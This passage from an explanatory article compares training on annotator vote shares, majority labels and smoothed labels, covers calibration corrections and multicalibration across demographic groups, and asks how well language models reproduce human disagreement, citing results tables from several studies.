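With the majority label, the slope is −0.2 every time, and training keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this equivalence for any number of labels and test it on CIFAR-10H. They trained a small image classifier on 8,000 of the photographs for 200 passes. One version learned from the vote shares, and another learned from a single vote drawn afresh for each image at the start of every pass. On the remaining 2,000 photographs, the two versions' predictions had nearly the same KL divergence from the votes, at 0.356 and 0.352. A classifier trained on majority labels had a divergence of 0.575.

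Drawing fresh votes requires several votes per image. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn vote for longer, the average loss rose from 0.50 with a new vote on every pass to 0.55 with a new vote every five passes, 0.61 every ten and 0.67 every fifty. If a dataset has only one vote per item, the vote never changes, and a large network can memorise it instead of learning how often people choose each label for similar items. Single votes still give the right target on average, but they don't guarantee the same result as fresh votes.

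As a control, the researchers also gave each image the votes of a different image. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten categories. But this control removes the correct category along with the pattern of disagreement, so it can't show that the pattern matters.

### Is any softening enough?

Label smoothing is a better control. It mixes each majority label with a uniform distribution. With $K$ labels and strength $\alpha$, the majority label gets a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other label gets $\alpha/K$. For three labels and a strength of 0.3, the targets are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for every item, whether the annotators were unanimous or almost evenly split. Label smoothing requires no extra votes, so if it worked as well as soft labels, there would be little reason to pay for more votes.

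Kohli tested this on the ChaosNLI items from the experiment on annotator numbers. Kohli started with DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter language model already trained on other NLI data, and trained it further on majority labels, on labels smoothed at five strengths, and on the vote shares of all 100 annotators. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels | Brier score against vote shares | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
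|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.769 | **0.036** | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | **0.778** | 0.098 | **0.079** | **0.136** | **0.643** |

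Of the seven models, the one trained on majority labels ranks first by ECE, and the one trained on vote shares ranks fifth. The Brier score and KL divergence both rank vote shares first and majority labels last. The KL comparison somewhat favours vote shares, because the model trained on them was trained to minimise KL divergence. None of the models was trained to optimise the Brier score or entropy correlation.

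Smoothing brings the model closer to the votes on average because it makes it less overconfident. But it doesn't help the model tell disputed items from clear ones, since every target has the same entropy. The entropy correlation never gets above 0.489, about the same as with majority labels, while vote shares raise it to 0.643. The difference is also visible when we divide the test items into thirds by how much the annotators disagreed. These are KL divergences:

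| Training target | Clearest third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing does slightly better than vote shares on the most disputed third, because its target of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 is close to how people split there. But on the clearest third, its error is more than twice that of vote shares.

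Training on vote shares also gave a higher entropy correlation than smoothing in Kohli's test on 20 held-out annotators, at 0.577 against at most 0.417. This suggests that the model learned more than the habits of these particular 100 annotators. The gap was wider with RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, at 0.615 against 0.366.

### Other tasks and models

Singh and colleagues found smaller improvements when they left a pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small network on its output. Training that network on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on a dataset of politeness ratings and 32% on a set of CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many disputed ones. The paper gives the average reduction across the three datasets as 32%, but the figures in its results table average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and hardly changed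 on the other two. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 training methods on six datasets. The 2025 version reports that training on soft labels or on each annotator's separate labels often did best across measures.

The same choice of target arises for chatbots that state their probabilities in words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model wrote down a probability for each label, and the reward depended either on the majority label or on how close the probabilities were to the vote shares. On ChaosNLI, they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes, where 0 is a perfect match:

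| Reward | Accuracy | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 0.375 |
| Majority label | 70% | 0.477 |
| Vote shares | 74% | 0.192 |
| Vote shares, weighted by disagreement | 77% | 0.181 |

Rewarding the majority label made the model better at naming the most popular answer but worse at predicting how many people would choose it. The weighting in the last row was meant to make disputed items count more, but the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each item separately. This should cancel the weight except on items where all annotators agree, so the reason for the extra improvement is unclear. On a dataset of emotional speech, the gains were much smaller. The distance fell from 0.640 without training to 0.580 with the majority label and 0.544 with weighted vote shares.

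### Soft labels or corrected labels?

Collecting more votes can also correct majority labels that came from small panels. A model trained on the new vote shares may then do better only because it has learned the more popular answer. Kohli's comparison avoids this because it takes both the majority labels and the vote shares from the same 100 votes. Studies that compare new vote shares with a dataset's old labels mix the effect of correcting the majority label with the effect of training on vote shares.

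Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated them in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic version in which a neural network blends pairs of digits. Their 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and each image received about six annotations. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The new annotations changed the top label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

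The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Comparing results from the first two shows the benefit of correcting the labels, and comparing results from the last two shows the benefit of keeping the disagreement. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most accurate of their three networks. Accuracy is agreement with the new majority label, in percentage points.

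| | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, disputed | Synthetic, unanimous | Synthetic, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained from corrected labels | −0.4 | −0.2 | +14.8 | +4.4 |
| Accuracy gained from soft labels | +1.6 | +2.9 | +4.0 | +4.4 |
| KL divergence, original labels | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| KL divergence, new majority labels | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| KL divergence, soft labels | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

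On unanimous synthetic images, most of the accuracy gain came from correcting the labels. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made all 18.8 points look like an effect of soft labels. On disputed images, however, soft labels reduced KL divergence by 60% for MNIST and 47% for the synthetic images even after correction. They barely changed it on unanimous images, where the soft label and the majority label are the same.

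The separation is cleaner for MNIST than for the synthetic images, whose original labels were themselves distributions produced by a model. Replacing those labels with new majority labels corrected the top label but also removed one kind of softness. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used small networks and simple digits, and they warn against assuming similar results for medical images or language.

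### Correcting a trained model

Tao and colleagues keep the trained model and adjust its logits using a separate set of calibration items. They showed that a temperature fitted to majority labels is usually too low, so they fit the correction to a different target. They offer versions of the method for developers with different amounts of annotator data.

The simplest version fits one temperature to the vote shares. A second fits it to one randomly drawn annotation per item. A third, which they call Dirichlet-Soft, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each label:

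$$f(x) = \text{softmax}(W z(x) + b)$$

With ten labels, $W$ and $b$ contain 110 numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling, so the correction can treat labels differently. For instance, it can learn that people who don't see a cat in a photograph usually see a dog.

The last version uses only majority labels. It computes $\bar\varepsilon$, which is one minus the average probability the model gives the majority label, and smooths every label by that amount before fitting the temperature. If the model gives the majority label 0.8 on average, $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and with ten labels the target is 0.82 for the majority label and 0.02 for each of the others.

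The table shows the ECE (in percent) against sampled labels for one or two models per dataset. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain photographs of skin lesions.

| Correction | Data needed | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ISIC, EfficientNet | ISIC, ViT | DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, majority labels | Majority labels | 4.29 | 10.55 | 18.72 | 17.04 | 22.25 |
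| Temperature, vote shares | Several votes per item | 1.51 | 3.22 | 9.76 | 7.10 | 5.13 |
| Temperature, one annotation | One vote per item | 1.45 | 2.82 | 10.09 | 7.47 | 5.07 |
| Matrix, vote shares | Several votes per item | 1.25 | 2.57 | 8.35 | 6.32 | 3.94 |
| Temperature, smoothed labels | Majority labels | 1.57 | 4.16 | 9.34 | 15.49 | 5.05 |

A single annotation per item works about as well as the full vote shares. On CIFAR-10H, the average over five random draws was 1.53%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, here to votes on 5,000 images, so the randomness in individual votes averages out, whereas a network with millions of weights can memorise them. The annotations must come from randomly chosen members of the reference population, the group whose judgements the model should match. If the same person labelled every image, the temperature would fit that person's judgements rather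 than the population's.

The matrix's extra flexibility helps only when it is fitted to the right target. When Tao and colleagues fitted it to majority labels, the error for ResNet-50 was 4.46%, slightly higher than with a single temperature.

The version without annotator data did surprisingly well, but it uses no information about how much people disagree. If annotators had split 60 to 40 on the same images instead of 95 to 5, with the same majority labels, it would have given the same temperature. It works when the model's average uncertainty happens to be similar to the disagreement among people. The two weren't similar for the ViT model on ISIC, where the method gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 for vote shares, and removed little of the error. A developer with only majority labels can't tell in advance whether the method will work, so collecting one fresh annotation on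 each of a few hundred items is safer.

The annotators in both medical datasets were simulated. For ISIC, Tao and colleagues generated nine dermatologists' answers per image from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions. Each simulated doctor had a 73% chance of answering "melanoma" for every melanoma, however clear the photograph was, whereas real doctors disagree more about some melanomas than others. The simulation also suits the matrix correction, which can learn confusions between labels but doesn't use the image. The results show that the methods can recover a known pattern of disagreement, but not how well they would match real dermatologists.

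### What a single temperature cannot learn

Temperature scaling divides every item's logits by the same number. Suppose a model gives two comments logits of 3 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", which is a 0.95 probability of "toxic". People split 95 to 5 on one comment and 60 to 40 on the other. The best temperature is about 2.4, which gives both comments a probability of 0.775. This matches the average of the two splits, and a large set of such pairs would have an ECE of zero against sampled labels. But the model is still off by 17.5 percentage points on every comment. A matrix correction would not fix this, because it also gives the same output whenever the logits are the same.

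Kohli's results show this on real data. After Kohli fitted temperatures to the vote shares, the best entropy correlation for a model trained on smoothed labels was 0.494, compared with 0.654 for one trained on vote shares. Fitting the temperatures improved the model's overall level of confidence but added almost no information about which items were disputed. A model can learn this from vote shares during training, when the features it extracts from the text can still change.

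One correction can have a better ECE than another and still match the distribution of judgements less closely. Tao and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which here adjusts only the confidence in the top label. On CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, it had the lowest ECE of all their methods, at 0.72%, but a worse Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling on majority labels. ECE alone is therefore not enough for choosing a correction when developers need the whole distribution, even if they measure ECE against individual votes.

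Tao and colleagues did not compare their corrections with soft-label training, so we don't know how much a developer gains by retraining the same model. Retraining makes the most sense when it matters which items are disputed, such as when a website wants to send contested comments to human moderators. If the aim is only to stop a model from being too confident on average, fitting a temperature to individual votes may be enough.

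The evidence comes from a few densely annotated datasets. Kohli, Singh et al., Wu et al. and Tao et al. all used ChaosNLI, so their agreement is weaker support than the same result on four independent datasets would be. ChaosNLI also focuses on disputed items, which probably makes soft labels look more useful than they would be on ordinary NLI data. Kohli notes that when everyone agrees on an item, its soft label is identical to its majority label, so the money spent on extra votes is wasted. Kohli also trained on vote shares for conversations that people had judged safe or unsafe, but without the comparison with label smoothing, so it is untested whether smoothing would do as well for safety judgements.

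## Whose judgements should the distribution describe?

A model that learns from vote shares learns the opinions of the people who voted. Suppose annotators come from two equally large groups. In group A, 90% would call a comment toxic, and in group B, 30% would. A model that gives the comment 0.6 is exactly right about the two groups together, but it is 0.3 too low for group A and 0.3 too high for group B. If 80% of the annotators come from group A, the expected share of "toxic" votes rises to

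$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If fewer than a third come from group A, most votes will be "not toxic", although nobody has changed their mind.

More votes from the 80–20 pool would only make the estimate of 0.78 more precise. Whether 0.78 or 0.6 is the right target depends on which population the distribution is meant to describe. Datasets often leave this unclear. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where many researchers recruit annotators, are younger and more often white than Americans in general. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found that developers of major language models have reported almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds since 2022.

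### The reference class problem

Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes a general version of this difficulty, in which the probability of an event can depend on how we classify it. Philosophers usually see this as a problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

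Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. We could look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but a different list of characteristics would give a different rate. Adding more characteristics may never lead to a stable answer, because fewer and fewer people match Sam until only he is left.

Annotators raise the same problem. If we want the probability that Ann will call a comment toxic, we could use the share of people who call this comment toxic (say 0.6) or the share of all comments that Ann calls toxic (say 0.1). Each leaves out something we know. If Ann's odds of saying "toxic" are usually a third of other people's, the odds for this comment fall from 1.5 to 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.33. Ann gives a single answer each time we ask. We could ask her about the same comment many times, but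 she might remember her earlier answers. Dawid similarly points out that when a student keeps retaking an exam, his confidence may depend on his earlier results.

Dawid doubts that there is a true individual risk to discover, but a forecast can still be right relative to the information it is based on. In our example, 0.6 is calibrated if the forecaster doesn't know the annotator's group. If the forecaster does know, the calibrated forecasts are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. These better-informed forecasts also have a better expected Brier score, 0.15 instead of 0.24.

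*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further than Dawid and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because probabilities are predictions that we construct with a model. On that view, we don't need to look for the one true probability. But a website still has to choose whose reactions its model should predict.

### Calibration within many groups

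Dawid also proposes a stricter test of forecasters. They should be calibrated on every subset of cases that someone could pick out with the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a practical version called multicalibration. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection $\mathcal{C}$, and the groups can overlap. If $X$ includes what we know about the annotator as well as the comment, and $Y$ is 1 when that annotator says "toxic", the condition is roughly

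$$\big|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\; X \in S) - p\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every } p$$

The table shows why the choice of groups matters. It gives the share of people in each of four equally large groups who would call a comment toxic.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 40 and over | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A model that always says 0.6 is calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but is off by 0.3 for everyone in the table. Multicalibration rules this out only if the collection of groups includes combinations such as younger women.

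A multicalibration algorithm finds a group in which some prediction is too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions by the size of the gap, and repeats. Correcting a gap of $d$ in a share $\mu$ of all cases lowers the Brier score by $\mu d^2$. Raising the prediction for younger women from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225, and correcting all four groups lowers it from 0.24 to 0.15. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this procedure can make any model multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but much faster as the smallest group gets smaller.

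To be calibrated for different groups of annotators, a model also needs the annotator's group as an input. If its only input is the comment, it gives the same number for groups A and B, so it can't be calibrated for both if they judge those comments differently. This applies to any toxicity classifier that gives each comment a single score. It can still be multicalibrated across groups of comments, such as those about religion.

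Averaging calibration error over everyone can hide large errors on small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the data and the model is off by 0.3 for it, the average rises by only 0.006. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the calibration error within the worst group. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration may overlook groups that nobody specified in advance. Even within a specified group, a model can be calibrated by giving every member the group's average.

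In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) apply the idea to subjective tasks. They group judgements by the values behind them, for instance by clustering annotators' written reasons, and add a penalty during training when predictions don't match a group's labels. They report better calibration across groups than earlier methods. But the version based on written reasons needs the annotator's reason at test time too, and a reason such as "this would hurt an innocent person" nearly reveals the label. A website wouldn't have that reason before the person had judged the comment. Grouping annotators by age or ethnicity, which the researchers also consider, avoids this problem.

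Multicalibration can also help when two models disagree. Suppose one model gives a set of comments a 0.8 probability of being toxic and another gives them 0.5. Whatever share of people call these comments toxic, at least one model is off by 0.15 or more. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a procedure that collects data on such cases, corrects the model that is wrong, and repeats until the two rarely disagree. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would be enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. This works only if both models are supposed to describe the same population. If one describes group A and the other group B, both may be right, and we can't decide which to use by collecting more data.

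### How much do groups differ?

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to measure differences between groups of raters. For one part of the dataset, they took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and removed 19 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Each of the remaining 104 rated all 350 conversations. They counted a conversation as unsafe in a rater's view if the rater reported any of 16 possible problems.

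Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these data. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. In a population with equal numbers of White and Black people, about 53% would call the conversation unsafe. With five White people for every Black person, the figure would fall to about 42%, which would change the majority label.

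With so few raters, the gap of 34 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 60 points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

They also used multilevel models, which estimate the effects of raters, groups and conversations together, to analyse 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Ethnicity, gender and age affected the ratings in combination, with especially strong effects for South Asian and East Asian women. A model calibrated for each ethnicity and each gender separately could therefore still be wrong about these women. The data include over 100,000 ratings of whole conversations, but only ten raters were Indigenous. If they rated more conversations, we would learn more about those ten people but little about how other Indigenous people would judge.

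### Do demographics predict individual labels?

Even if groups differ on average, knowing a person's group may do little to predict how that person will label a comment. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model, to predict each person's labels. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

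When the test included new texts but familiar annotators, demographic information helped a little and the annotator's identification number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. With annotators the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The researchers also compared annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination. Demographics helped mainly with the unique ones, which suggests that the model was using their characteristics to identify individual annotators.

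Groups may still have different opinions. Suppose 65% of group A and 55% of group B would call a comment toxic. The best guess for every annotator is "toxic", so knowing the group doesn't change any predicted label. Orlikowski and colleagues evaluated models with the F1 score, which depends on predicted labels and so wouldn't reflect this difference. Even the Brier score would improve only from 0.24 to 0.2375. But recruiting everyone from group A would overstate the share of a balanced population that would call the comment toxic by five percentage points. Demographics can therefore matter for choosing a pool of annotators even when they are nearly useless for predicting one person's answer.

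Other results are mixed. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found, according to Orlikowski and colleagues, that demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotators' identification numbers did. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues report that race was an important predictor in that study of hate speech, but gender and education were not. Annotators' use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem also helped predict ratings.

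Two papers look for better ways to describe groups. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticises earlier work for mostly reducing disagreement to one social characteristic at a time. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) keeps several labels from each group instead of one representative label. It aims to avoid the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's trend applies to each of its members. In our example, treating "not toxic" as group B's opinion would ignore 30% of its members.

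### Choosing a panel

Developers can also choose explicitly whose opinions a model should represent. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a website's staff fill the 12 seats of a simulated jury by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The software draws matching annotators from the training data, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, so the outcome depends less on which individuals it drew.

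The method works only if the model can predict individual annotators. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier was off by 0.90 on average. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and one also given their individual identities was off by 0.61. Group information alone provided less than a third of the improvement, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' results. The ordinary classifier's average error was also larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). With both kinds of information, the errors were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.62. These results are for annotators whose other ratings were in the training data.

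Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, where White annotators did 74% of the labelling. The juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. The comparison also changed the model, so some reversals may have come from the new model's greater accuracy rather than from the makeup of the juries. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original dataset would separate the two effects.

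The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. With six seats each for groups A and B, the average probability of "toxic" is 0.6. Giving two of group A's seats to group B lowers it to 0.5, and giving three lowers it to 0.45. If the website removes comments that score 0.5 or more, the comment's author can see that reassigning three seats would have reversed the removal.

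### Should datasets preserve disagreement?

Perspectivists argue that datasets should keep annotators' differing judgements because the differences contain information, but they don't all define perspectivism the same way. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* uses "weak perspectivism" for approaches that take the differences into account but still produce one label. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), weak perspectivism keeps the separate labels, and strong perspectivism also uses them in training and evaluation.

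Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose ratings are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may know more about the comment than the others. If a comment contains a coded insult against a small community, the average rating may itself reflect prejudice or ignorance. A simple average also ignores that a model's decisions have unequal consequences for different people.

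According to these arguments, keeping disagreement leads to better data or fairer models. Xu and colleagues go further and call preserving it a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because disagreement reflects the diversity of human values. On their view, we should want to preserve it even if a model trained on majority labels would score better or cost less.

One objection is that some of this diversity is prejudice. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if someone selects racist jurors, the model will be racist. A perspectivist can reply that keeping a vote on record doesn't mean acting on it, and that majority labels don't remove a prejudice that most annotators share. Individual votes at least let people see the prejudice and argue for excluding it. This is a good reason to publish the votes, but not to train a model to reproduce them all. Prejudice also makes it harder to defend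 the claim that preserving diversity is an end in itself. Xu and colleagues exclude errors such as misclicks, but that exclusion doesn't cover sincere prejudice. If we may leave it out, we need a further moral principle for deciding which differences are worth preserving.

Critics also object that some annotators know more than others. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts may have recognised dangers that the others missed, but they also wrote guidelines for this kind of work and may have applied a stricter standard. The best informed people aren't always the experts or the majority, either. On the lynching conversation, they may have been the Black raters.

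*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate competence from genuine differences between groups. Its statistical model allows each group to have its own correct label and assumes that annotators either give that label or answer carelessly. This protects a competent minority group from being outvoted, but not a minority within a group. In our example, the model would have to treat the 30% of group B who say "toxic" as careless. The researchers acknowledge that real groups probably vary more than their model allows. Fleisig and colleagues describe another way to catch careless annotators, which is to include items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them. Only answers to those items count towards the check, so annotators can't fail it for holding unusual opinions on the rest.

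A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if its dataset preserves many opinions about it. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling but records which judges dissented. The record can help people challenge the ruling later, but the court still needs a rule for reaching one.

### What sampling and reweighting can repair

Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from opinion surveys. Researchers should first define the target population, then recruit enough people from each relevant group, and correct any remaining imbalance with poststratification. This means estimating the share in each group separately and weighting it by the group's share of the population, $W_g$:

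$$\hat\pi = \sum_g W_g \, \hat\pi_g$$

For the pool with 80% from group A, weighting the groups equally brings the estimate back from 0.78 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The new estimate is less precise because half of its weight rests on a fifth of the annotators. With 100 annotators, its standard error is 0.054, compared with 0.039 for a balanced pool. The unbalanced pool would need about 194 annotators to match the precision of a balanced pool of 100.

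Reweighting can't help a group that has no annotators. It also fails when a group's annotators are unlike the rest of the group. If the members of group B who sign up for annotation work call the comment toxic 50% of the time, instead of 30%, the reweighted estimate is 0.7 no matter how many of them we recruit. Random sampling from the whole population would avoid this if everyone took part, but people can refuse.

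Defining groups by more characteristics can make the people within each group more alike, but it also leaves fewer people in each. Three age groups, five ethnic groups and two genders make 30 combinations, so the 104 DICES raters would average between three and four per combination. Multilevel models can make estimates for small groups more stable by using information from similar groups, but they may hide what is distinctive about a small group. Detailed records also threaten annotators' privacy. In Orlikowski and colleagues' data, four characteristics were enough to single out some individuals.

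Reweighting also requires individual votes and information about who cast them. If a dataset contains only majority labels, we can't work out what a different pool of annotators would have said. Fleisig and colleagues warn that a few people can supply most of the labels when nobody limits how much each person annotates. In that case, we may learn little from the data about anyone else's judgements.

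Even with a perfect sample, someone has to choose how to weight the groups. A website that wants to predict how its readers will react should weight each group by its share of the readership. If it wants to protect the people a comment attacks, it may give their judgements more weight than their share. For our comment, weighting the groups equally gives 0.6, and giving group A three-quarters of the weight gives 0.75. Both can be accurate estimates for their own weighting, so choosing between them means deciding how much each group's reactions should count.

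## Do language models and reward models reproduce human disagreement?

Recruiting a well-chosen panel for every new task is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to estimate people's judgements instead. The model has usually not been trained on votes for that task, but its training text contains many human opinions and arguments.

### Three ways to get a distribution

Suppose we want a language model's estimate for the comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so we can ask whether the comment is toxic and look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no". We can also ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of people would call the comment toxic.

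The first two methods normally agree if the model answers immediately, because the software samples each answer according to the token probabilities. They can differ if the model reasons in writing first, since the answer then depends on that reasoning. Stated percentages can differ from both because they estimate how people would answer, rather than how the model would. A model can, without contradiction, give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and state that 40% of people would say "no".

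How closely a model matches human disagreement depends a great deal on how its distribution is obtained. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They asked each question 100 times, each time telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, race, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. When they instead asked the model once for the whole distribution, the distance was 0.22.

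The pooled answers varied too little. For 57% of the tested combinations of person and question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, but real people who share six characteristics don't all agree. If 60% of every demographic group would call a comment toxic, and the model always gives each group's most common answer, 100% of the pooled answers will call it toxic, however carefully we choose the groups.

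We might try to add variety by raising the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before each draw. But when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. In some tests of this kind, the top two logits were more than 14 apart. To get a 70–30 split from a gap of 14, we would need a temperature of

$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

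Even at the highest available setting, 2, the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 draws. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options worked better, reducing the distance from the survey results to 0.36.

Much of the problem comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of this training. The average distance from the target distribution was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three further stages.

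Token probabilities and stated percentages often give different answers as the most likely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026) asked three open models, two from 2024 and one from 2025, to answer the World Values Survey as people from 66 countries and regions would. On average, the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of the questions. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers but slightly too even, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people. The token probabilities were far too concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51.

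Evenly spread percentages can also match a population by accident. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1 for percentages without naming a country, the result matched Mongolia second best among the 66 places, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options.

Liu and colleagues suggest averaging the two distributions, with weights that usually preserve the top answer from the token probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised the share of matching top answers from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the distance from people's opinions from 0.29 to 0.34. Averaging therefore makes sense for describing what a model will answer, but the stated percentages are better for predicting people's opinions.

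### How well do the answers match people's?

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated sampling on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment using 28 categories, such as anger, gratitude and "neutral". Four chatbots each labelled every comment 40 times, at four temperatures. The paper also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on this dataset.

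| Model | Year of release | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The chatbots' answers varied only slightly more on comments that divided people. The entropy of three to five votes is a very noisy measure of disagreement, so we shouldn't expect a correlation near 1, but RoBERTa's correlation with the same measure was twice as high as the chatbots'. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated because the comments came from the corpus it was trained on.

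Even when all annotators chose the same emotion for a comment, the chatbots' divergence from their labels was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The chatbots were prompted to list every emotion that applied, which may explain part of this divergence. If everyone chose "annoyance" and a model always answered "annoyance" and "disapproval", the divergence would be 0.31. The models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as approval and realization.

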